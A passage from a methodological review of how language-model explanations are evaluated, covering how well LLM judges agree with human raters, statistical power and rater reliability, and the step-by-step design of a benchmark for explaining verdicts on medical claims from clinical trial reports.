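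The scores in the main experiment also seem inconsistent with those in the user study. In the user study, GPT-5-mini judged that its own explanations met about 3.5 of the four criteria on average. In the main experiment, it gave explanations based on the same sources of information an average of only 1.36 out of six. The user study left out four of the 12 bugs, but even if the explanations for those four had failed every criterion, the average in the main experiment should have been at least 2.3. Either the judging or the explanations must have differed between the two, so the user study may not validate the main scores.

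#### When most scores are at the top of the scale

Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, had language models classify images and explain their answers in words. A judge scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. Three researchers scored a sample of 192 explanations, with two of them scoring each one.

One of the study's measures of agreement gives 1 point for identical scores, 0.75 for scores one apart and 0 for anything else. On this measure, conciseness had the highest agreement of the nine criteria, at 0.92. But the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the people's was only 0.498.

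The lenient measure and the correlation are both correct. The judge's average conciseness scores were between 4.81 and 4.97 for every type of explanation, so nearly all its scores were 5. If people gave 80% of explanations a 5 and the rest a 4, a judge that always answered 5 would score 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.75, or 0.95, on the lenient measure without distinguishing between explanations. The lenient measure shows that the judge rarely makes large errors, but a benchmark that compares methods depends more on how well the judge ranks explanations, which the correlation measures.

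The correlations for the other criteria ranged from 0.234, for whether the explanation correctly counted the important things in the image, to 0.741, for whether it mentioned all of them. The correlation for whether every claim was true of the image was also low, at 0.376. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues attribute this to the high scores that most explanations received, not to an unreliable judge. They may be right, but then the sample can't show that the judge detects false claims.

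#### XAI-Arena's pooled correlation

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's ratings with those of 48 people and report a correlation of 0.693. The people rated explanations about one phone customer, and the main comparison covers four of them on eight criteria. Averaging over people and combining the criteria gives 32 pairs of ratings.

Such a correlation can be high even if the judge can't tell which explanation is better. Take two invented explanations and two criteria:

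| | Judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| First explanation, clarity | 6 | 5 |
| Second explanation, clarity | 5 | 6 |
| First explanation, help with decisions | 3 | 2 |
| Second explanation, help with decisions | 2 | 3 |

The judge rates the first explanation higher on both criteria, while people rate the second higher. The rank correlation over all four rows is still 0.60, because the judge and people both rate each explanation higher for clarity than for helpfulness. A similar effect may have occurred in XAI-Arena, where GPT-5.4's average ratings ranged from 5.70 for clarity to 2.89 for actionability (help with the next step).

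The separate correlations were 1.000 for simplicity, 0.389 for clarity and −0.894 for actionability, where the judge ranked the four explanations almost in the opposite order from people. One reason could be that GPT-5.4 generally gave its highest actionability ratings to DiCE, which lists changes that would alter a prediction. In one printed example, DiCE suggests raising a customer's total charges from about 221 to 8,285, which nobody could easily act on.

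With only four explanations, none of these figures means much. Four items can be ranked in 24 ways, so a random ranking has a 1 in 12 chance of either matching people's ranking or exactly reversing it. Even the correlation of 1.000 is therefore not significant at the usual 5% level. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call the separate results exploratory and recommend using LLM judges to supplement people.

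#### Judges and users on compressed models

Developers often compress language models by storing their parameters less precisely. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes the models' explanations worse. In its user study, 48 native English speakers rated explanations for e-SNLI from 1 to 5 on trustworthiness and coherence. They generally rated explanations from the uncompressed models higher.

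Three LLM judges rated the same material, and none of their ratings correlated significantly with human ratings. For written explanations, the highest correlations were 0.507 for trustworthiness (p = 0.093) and 0.498 for coherence (p = 0.100). For a second type of explanation, in which the model edits the input to change its own answer, all the correlations were weak or negative.

Each correlation is calculated from 12 averages, one for each combination of three model sizes and four levels of precision. The two highest correlations, for coherence and trustworthiness, depend on a single average, for a 32-billion-parameter model compressed with the AWQ method. People and judges both rated this model badly. Recalculating from the published averages without it lowers the correlation for coherence to about 0.17 and makes the correlation for trustworthiness negative.

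High scores were a problem here too. For coherence, one judge gave the maximum average of 5.00 to seven of the 12 groups, while people's averages ranged from 2.47 to 3.71. Wang and colleagues suggest that compression changes explanations only slightly, and that the judges may rely on surface features such as fluency and length.

### Why the results differ

LLM judges do better on some criteria than on others, but there is no simple rule about which criteria suit them. They can do badly even when a criterion is objective. In the image study, the judge did worst at checking counts, which have a right answer. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues found that people also struggled to apply that criterion consistently, and that judges from two different model families had a correlation of only 0.17 on it.

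How well an LLM judge agrees with people also depends on the material. A judge can compare a statistics solution with a correct one, but what a person meant by a remark is less clear-cut. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models write one-sentence interpretations of remarks by mathematics teachers and their interviewers. Trained raters scored 60 of these. The LLM judge's scores followed broad differences between the models, but often differed from the raters' scores for individual sentences, especially when the meaning was not literal.

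Averaging explains part of this pattern, because errors on individual items can cancel out. It also helps explain why G-Eval matched the experts' average ratings of Indian legal explanations so closely. But averages are easy to rank only if the systems differ substantially, and the compressed models did not.

Finally, judges may agree with each other because they make the same mistakes. In the study of compressed models, two judges had a correlation of 0.862 on the trustworthiness of written explanations, much higher than either had with people. Among the judges of statistics solutions, LLaMA and Mistral had a correlation of 0.851, perhaps because Nagarkar and colleagues had trained both on the same material. Agreement between judges can show that a score doesn't depend on one model, but it can't replace a comparison with people.

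Model judges can also disagree with each other. When Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues repeated 9,988 ratings with Claude Opus 4.7, the correlation between its ratings and GPT-5.4's ranged from 0.394 to 0.797 depending on the criterion. Claude's and a Mistral model's ratings of how understandable the explanations were overall had a correlation of −0.015.

### How many explanations a comparison needs

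By coincidence, two of these studies report the same correlation, 0.498. One is for coherence, from 12 averages, and the other is for conciseness, from 192 explanations. They provide very different amounts of evidence. To calculate a 95% interval for a correlation r based on n items, one first converts it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

then adds and subtracts 1.96 / √(n − 3), and converts both ends back. For r = 0.498, z is 0.547. With 12 items, the margin is 1.96 / 3, or 0.653, so z could be anywhere from −0.107 to 1.200. Converted back, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.83. With 192 items, the interval is 0.38 to 0.60. (The formula is approximate for rank correlations.)

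The result for 12 averages is therefore compatible with both a useless judge and a very good one, so the lack of significance does not show that the judge failed.

A similar formula gives the number of items needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation at the 5% level:

n = (2.80 / z)² + 3

| True correlation | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 14 |

With 12 items, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value is about 0.73 or higher. Even 85 items give only a rough estimate. An observed correlation of 0.30 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.48.

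The items here are explanations, or systems if the study compares averages. Extra raters make each item's rating more accurate but do not add items. The 12 people in the software study produced 288 labels for each criterion, but these cover only 24 explanations of eight bugs. Three explanations of the same bug also tend to have similar strengths and faults, so they provide less evidence than explanations of three different bugs.

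### When raters disagree

Unreliable ratings lower the correlation that any automatic measure can reach. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between explanations, with the rest being noise. For a measure with no noise of its own,

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Even a perfect measure can't be expected to exceed the square root of the reliability. Averaging several people's ratings raises this limit. If a single rating has a reliability of R, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

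kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

The table assumes that R is 0.40. The last column is for a measure whose true correlation with people's opinion is 0.70.

| Raters per explanation | Reliability | Highest expected correlation | Correlation if the true value is 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.65 |

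Disagreement between raters limits how strongly a benchmark's scores can correlate with human ratings. A correlation of 0.44 is disappointing if the limit is 1 but quite good if it is 0.63, so a study should report rater agreement beside every correlation. In the study of compressed models, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71 for written explanations and 0.64 for edited inputs. Treating these values as reliabilities gives limits of roughly 0.84 and 0.80, so disagreement between raters probably isn't the main reason for the weak and negative correlations.

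This calculation treats disagreement as noise, but people can disagree because they need different things. Suppose five experienced programmers rate a technical explanation 5 and a simple one 1, while five beginners do the opposite. Both explanations average 3, so there is no difference between the averages for a measure to predict. But a separate measure for each group could predict that group's ratings perfectly.

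To tell noise from stable differences between raters, researchers can ask the same people to rate the same explanations again a few weeks later. If people contradict their own earlier ratings, the disagreement between raters is largely noise. If they give the same ratings again, the disagreement reflects stable differences, and adding more raters will not remove it. Researchers can then check whether the differences are related to something they know about the raters, such as experience, and report results for each group. The disagreement about brevity in the software study might be of this kind, since an expert may need fewer words than a beginner.

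XAI-Arena simulates such differences by telling the judge to act as a developer, data scientist, manager or end user. GPT-5.4 rated the simplicity of explanations 1.84 points lower on average as an end user than as a developer. But the comparison with people averaged the judge's scores across the four roles and did not divide the participants into matching groups, so it provides no evidence that real end users and developers would differ in this way.

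### Improving the comparison

The most useful remedy is to include bad explanations in the sample. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues divided their material into 64 groups by model, dataset and type of explanation, and included at least one wrongly classified image from every group that had one. This helps, though a wrong answer can come with a clear and concise explanation. For criteria that nearly every explanation passes, a designer could deliberately damage some explanations and add them to the sample, for example by removing a "not" or padding a short explanation with repetition.

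Some precautions take little effort. Porbeck and colleagues randomised the order of the bugs and the position of the explanations on the screen, so that no explanation benefited from always coming first. Removing the names of explanation methods would stop raters and judges from relying on the methods' reputations. If researchers adjust a judge's instructions until it agrees with people, they need to test it on new explanations, because the instructions may work only for the first set.

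An LLM judge that fails to match people on single explanations may still be good enough for a first screening of models. Han and colleagues recommend using LLM judges to eliminate weak models and having people make the finer distinctions. This is reasonable when the models differ clearly, but when the differences are as small as those between compressed versions of a model, the judge could eliminate the wrong version.

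Researchers can also use a small sample of human judgements to correct a judge's average. Suppose a judge passes 90% of 5,000 explanations as brief enough. People assess a random 200 of them and pass 58%, while the judge passes 90% of the same 200. Subtracting the 32-point difference from the judge's overall pass rate gives a corrected estimate of 58%.

The better the judge distinguishes between explanations, the more it improves this estimate. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of error of about 7 points. If a judge agreed with people on 95% of explanations, and was too strict as often as it was too lenient, combining its labels with theirs would reduce the margin to about 3 points. If its passes were unrelated to people's, as they nearly were in the software study, the margin would be about 8 points, and the researchers would do better to use the human labels alone.

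## Assembling a benchmark for one task

A medical editor wants to publish the sentence "Aspirin shortens headaches more than a placebo does" and has a trial report to support it. A language model reads both, judges whether the report supports the claim, and explains its verdict. Evidence Inference, the dataset of trial reports in ERASER, provides much of the material for a benchmark of such explanations, but the designers still have to make several choices, each with a drawback.

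### Purpose and form

The editor mainly needs to catch wrong verdicts before publication. For that, a sentence from the report that settles the question is enough, however the model found it. But the publisher also needs to know whether the model's verdicts come from the reports or from memorised facts about famous trials, which won't help with a new trial. The benchmark therefore has to test faithfulness as well. Leaving out this test would make the benchmark cheaper but could favour a model that fails on next month's reports.

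The claim should name the treatment, the comparison and the outcome, and the model should check it against one given report. In *Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025), five clinical experts tried a harder version of this task, judging health claims from Reddit using ten trial abstracts per claim. In the final round, which covered five claims, kappa for the overall verdict was 0.124, and in 20 of 25 judgements the expert found no relevant abstract. Some claims were too vague to check, such as the claim that herbs help with "regulating the cycle". Fixing the report and the comparison avoids most of these problems, but the benchmark then can't measure how well a system finds evidence or handles the vague claims people make.

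*Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (2026) provides a suitable format for the explanation, consisting of a word-for-word quotation, a note on context (for example, that the study used only mice) and a justification of one or two sentences. The note and justification help the editor see which comparison a quoted number refers to, and the quotation lets them check the justification without searching a report of about 4,200 words.

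Designers also have to decide whether the model should choose its evidence before or after it reaches a verdict. *SemEval-2023 Task 7* (2023), a competition on checking statements against trial records, found that choosing evidence first did not improve the verdicts, but it also warns that choosing evidence afterwards leads to confirmation bias. The benchmark could allow both orders and record which one each system uses.

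### The answer key

Lehman, Barzilay and colleagues (2019), in *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*, divided the work on the original dataset among three groups of doctors. One doctor wrote a question, answered it and marked the evidence. A second answered it independently, and a third checked both answers. A pilot revealed confusion that would otherwise have ended up in the answer key. Agreement between three doctors was only 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha. After feedback on systematic problems, the doctors revised their answers to the same questions and reached 0.84. On 113 new questions they reached 0.75, which is a better guide to what a new project can expect.

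*Evidence Inference 2.0* (DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), the dataset's second version, has 12,616 questions about 3,346 articles. Of the newly collected questions, 48.4% could be answered from the abstract alone, so using only abstracts would save reading time but lose about half of the questions. In 62.9% of the new articles, at least two questions have different answers, so a model can't succeed just by judging the article's general tone.

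The dataset's three answers are an increase, a decrease and no significant difference. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) has models judge health claims as supported, contradicted or unaddressed. "No significant difference" fits none of these verdicts well, because a small trial can miss a real effect. It should be a fourth verdict, since the editor would correct the sentence differently if the trial had found that aspirin lengthened headaches than if it had found no clear effect.

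Lehman and colleagues removed questions that the report could not answer, so the designers have to write the "unaddressed" claims themselves. They also need false claims that can't be identified from their wording alone. For *NLI4CT* (2023), Jullien, Valentino and colleagues had experts write a true statement about a trial and then turn it into a false one of similar length and style. The 2,400 statements took about 260 hours of work, or 6.5 minutes each.

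Finally, doctors should mark all the evidence for each claim in the test reports, so that a system doesn't lose points for quoting a valid passage they overlooked. At the rates ERASER reported, having two doctors mark each of 300 reports would take 310 hours and cost $7,800. Using one doctor per report would halve the cost, but then nobody could measure how often doctors agree.

### Testing faithfulness by editing the report

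Deleting the quoted sentence would be a poor test of whether the model relied on it. Trial reports usually repeat their main result in the abstract, the results and the discussion, so the verdict might not change even if the model had.

A better test is to change the result everywhere it appears, for example from a clear reduction in headache length to no significant difference. The verdict should change, and the new explanation should quote the new result. Changing an unrelated result should have no effect. If the verdict doesn't change after the first edit, the model may be relying on the title or on its memory of the trial. One drawback is that every table, percentage and p-value must be changed consistently. If any are missed, the test partly measures how the model handles contradictions.

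Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, suggests such edits as future work and reports a simpler test. Li's model answered 92.7% of the Evidence Inference test questions correctly. Li also swapped the treatment and the comparison in the questions, which should have reversed every "increased" or "decreased" answer, but only 66.5% of these answers reversed. The model can therefore be very accurate and still often ignore which treatment is being compared with which.

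In *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024) also edited the statements instead of the reports. They use "faithfulness" to mean a model's ability to change its answer when the meaning changes, but this measures the model's verdicts, not its explanations. A benchmark that also reports the faithfulness of explanations should give the two measures different names.

### Baselines

The scores below are for answers to Evidence Inference questions. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three possible answers. Scoring differed slightly between the 2020 and 2026 systems.

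| System and input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 0.20 |
| Li's model, question only | 0.44 |
| 2020 classifier, question only | 0.51 |
| Li's model, question and title | 0.53 |
| 2020 pipeline, full article | 0.78 |
| 2020 classifier, evidence marked by doctors | 0.85 |
| Li's model, selected text from the article | 0.92 |

Without the middle rows, a designer might take a score of 0.53 as a sign that the model had used the report. The evidence-only score was meant as an upper limit for the type of model used in 2020, but a newer model has exceeded it, so such limits need updating too.

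The explanations need their own baselines. One baseline could quote a random sentence from the results section. Another could quote the sentence that shares the most words with the claim, as a simple program by Lehman and colleagues did before looking for a p-value. As a baseline for the justifications, designers can substitute ones that another model wrote for the same verdict.

### Criteria and a study with editors

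An explanation could pass every test so far and still mislead the editor. Suppose the aspirin trial included only people with migraine, but the claim is about headaches in general. The quotation is accurate and the model relied on it, but the editor also needs to know who took part.

Doctors and editors should therefore write a list of criteria, preferably before they see a model's draft. One prompt in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* breaks a claim into population, intervention, comparison and outcome, which is a good starting point. The list could also require the size of the effect and any important harms. The scoring should penalise omissions, which T-FIX's scoring does not. A single list for all reports takes less work than one per report but will miss unusual problems, such as a trial that stopped early.

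In the human study, editors would accept or reverse verdicts with the report at hand. Some would see only the verdict, some the verdict and quotation, and some the full explanation. The main results would be how many wrong verdicts they catch, how many correct ones they reverse and how long they take. If the model were as accurate as Li's, 100 claims would include only about seven wrong verdicts. The designers could raise the share of wrong verdicts to half, but editors who see so many errors may become more suspicious than usual.

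An easier option is to ask experts which explanation they find most helpful, as in the user study for the attribution tool *CafGa* (2025). This would show which explanations editors prefer, but not whether the explanations help them make fewer mistakes.

### A hidden test set

DeYoung and colleagues released ERASER's test sets publicly, partly because they did not consider the choice of measures settled. They planned to add hidden test sets later. Public test sets let anyone examine a system's errors. But as Li points out, the test answers for Evidence Inference have been public since 2019, so no evaluation on them can be blind.

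New trial reports are safer only if the benchmark's designers check when each trial finished collecting its main data. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, gave four models the designs of 675 cancer trials, without their titles or registry numbers. The models returned the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 66% of the trials whose results had appeared in the registry since 2025. Those trials had all finished collecting their main data before the model's training cutoff, so their outcomes could already have been known.

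*CT Open* (2026), a benchmark for predicting trial outcomes, searches the web and databases for earlier results and excludes any trial that has them. The aspirin benchmark could do the same and use only results that first became public after the tested models' cutoffs. This would leave fewer reports, and the designers would have to wait for new ones. They should also keep all claims about one report in the same part of the data, or a system could be trained on a report and then tested on it.

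Licences also matter for any later publication of the reports. Li classified only 170 of the 333 Evidence Inference test articles as permissively licensed. Using only such articles would simplify publication but might under-represent some journals.

### Combining the scores

The benchmark now has several scores, and which system ranks first can depend on how much weight each score gets. Here are invented results for two systems.

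| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the doctors' evidence | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Correct response to edited reports | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Expert criteria met | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Average with weights of 40%, 20% and 40% | 0.76 | 0.72 |

System A wins if the editing test gets less than about 29% of the weight and the other two scores split the rest equally. The data do not determine whether the editing test should count for 20% or 33%.

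In SemEval-2024 Task 2, the teams with the highest F1 did not have the highest average over the three scores. The two teams with the top F1, 0.80, averaged 0.81 and 0.78, while two teams with an F1 of 0.78 had the highest average, 0.84.

#### One average

An average gives a clear ranking, which helps someone choosing between many systems. But good quotations can raise the average of a model that ignores the report. System A can rank first even though it responds correctly to only half of the edits.

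#### Minimum standards

In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) trained a program called REX to reject poor explanations. In their main experiments, an explanation counted as good only if it was faithful, stable and plausible. REX separated good from bad explanations better than versions that used only one of these properties. This result follows partly from how the test defined a good explanation, since a program that checks only stability can't detect an implausible one. The experiments also used tables instead of text.

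They then collected people's ratings of 1,050 explanations of a model that predicts whether a football shot will be a goal. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, REX scored 0.64 at identifying the explanations people rated well, while the model's own confidence scored 0.46. The editor therefore shouldn't assume that a confident verdict comes with a good explanation.

With a minimum of 0.60 on every score, System B passes and System A fails. With a minimum of 0.75 for evidence, both fail. The minimums are as much a matter of judgement as the weights, and a tiny difference in a score near a minimum can decide whether a system passes.

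It also matters whether the standards apply to averages or to each explanation. A system might meet each of three standards in 90% of its explanations, but the share that meets all three could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. The editor reads one explanation at a time, so the share that meets all three is more useful than the separate rates.

#### A results board

DeYoung and colleagues preferred to call ERASER's leaderboard a "results board", on which no measure takes priority. This suits researchers with different aims, but it gives no overall ranking to an editor who has to buy one system, and readers may average the scores themselves.

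For this task, the publisher should set minimum standards before seeing any results, because an editor can't compensate for a model that ignores the report. The public benchmark should show each score separately, so that a publisher with other priorities can apply its own minimum standards.

### What other tasks can reuse

Many tasks can share a data format. ERASER stores inputs, rationales and outputs in one format for all seven datasets. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026) describes how Evidence Inference keeps its questions, annotations, data splits and article texts in separate linked files. A legal benchmark could use the same layout, with court judgments in place of clinical trial reports. It could also reuse baselines such as random passages and missing inputs.

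To calculate confidence intervals, Li repeatedly drew random samples of articles, keeping all the questions about each article together. Treating the questions as independent would usually make the intervals too narrow. Before testing the model, Li registered four criteria for success with an outside research archive, a step that any benchmark could require.

Rationale length can't be standardised across tasks. In ERASER's training data, the average marked passage has 39 tokens in clinical trial reports but fewer than two in e-SNLI. A five-word limit would suit e-SNLI but make most of the trial evidence unusable.

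Expert criteria and acceptable error rates differ between tasks. When Li accepted only the 80% of answers in which the model was most confident, 2.6% of them were wrong, compared with 7.3% of all answers. An error rate of 2.6% might be low enough for sorting a backlog of claims but not for publishing advice on drug doses.

#### How far shared software goes

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is a Python toolkit with eight attribution methods and measures of faithfulness, plausibility and complexity (how widely an explanation spreads importance across words). It includes the film review, HateXplain and e-SNLI datasets, and users can add others for classification. It can also use a language model to describe the word scores in prose.

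In a test on film reviews, DeepLIFT had the best overall faithfulness scores, SHAP the best plausibility scores and Integrated Gradients the best complexity scores. The software makes such comparisons easy, but someone still has to decide which property matters.

Twenty people tried the toolkit and rated it from 1 to 5. Average ratings were above 3 on every criterion for both more and less experienced users. People with less experience of natural language processing gave higher ratings on most criteria, though the experienced users found the results easier to interpret. Only 11 had used similar tools and could compare the toolkit with them. The study took place before the toolkit included written descriptions, so it doesn't show whether those help. It also didn't test whether people chose better explanation methods with the toolkit than without it.

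This is a common limitation. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), which presents a tool for studying a model's internal parts, acknowledges that its user study covered only subjective ratings and short-term use.

Dhaini and colleagues report that, among other toolkits, Captum has 22 attribution methods but only two measures, ferret has five methods and six measures, and Inseq handles generated text but has no built-in measures. They say OpenXAI and Quantus cover several kinds of data but have no measures designed for text. *ExplainBench* (2025) standardises how users run SHAP, LIME and DiCE and how the results look. It also fixes the software versions so that others can repeat the tests.

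For the aspirin benchmark, EvalxNLP could score highlighted words once the designers had converted the claims and evidence into its format. The designers would still have to edit the reports, write the criteria and recruit the editors.

### Keeping the benchmark usable

Test material can enter a model's training data by accident. Li first trained the model on another medical dataset and later found that ten Evidence Inference test articles shared sentences with abstracts in that dataset. The full-data version of the model was no more accurate on questions about these articles, but there were only 37 such questions. Replacing the hidden set every year would limit the damage but would make scores from different years harder to compare.

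Developers can also tune a system to a test without seeing its answers. Li used an earlier model's results on the same test set to make three choices for the final study, including the choice not to use a larger base model, and disclosed all three. SemEval-2024 Task 2 received more than 1,200 submissions, so some of the top scores are probably partly due to luck. Limiting submissions would reduce this problem, but it would not stop a team from training a wrapper like the one that raised deletion scores, so the organisers should run the explained model themselves where they can.

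Commercial models can change or disappear. Fezzi requested Gemini 3.5 Flash twice in October 2026, about a week apart, and the second time Google supplied Gemini 3.6 Flash under the old name. The score for predicting which trials would finish rose from 0.815 to 0.868. Fezzi had also changed the prompts slightly, but the other three models' scores rose by at most 0.018, so most of the increase probably came from the new model.

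Fezzi stored every reply so that others can check the results. An explanation benchmark should do the same for the edited reports, because nobody can run a new faithfulness test on a model that no longer exists. Including at least one model with downloadable weights would allow new tests later.

The answer key should last longer than the expert criteria, because a report's findings don't change when medical opinion does. For example, in 2016 an international task force removed the SIRS checklist from its definition of sepsis, although doctors still use it for screening. T-FIX gives credit for a positive SIRS result, so its experts would need to reconsider that criterion if screening practice changed too. The aspirin benchmark's criteria should have a date and a scheduled review, and the organisers should rescore stored explanations whenever the criteria change.
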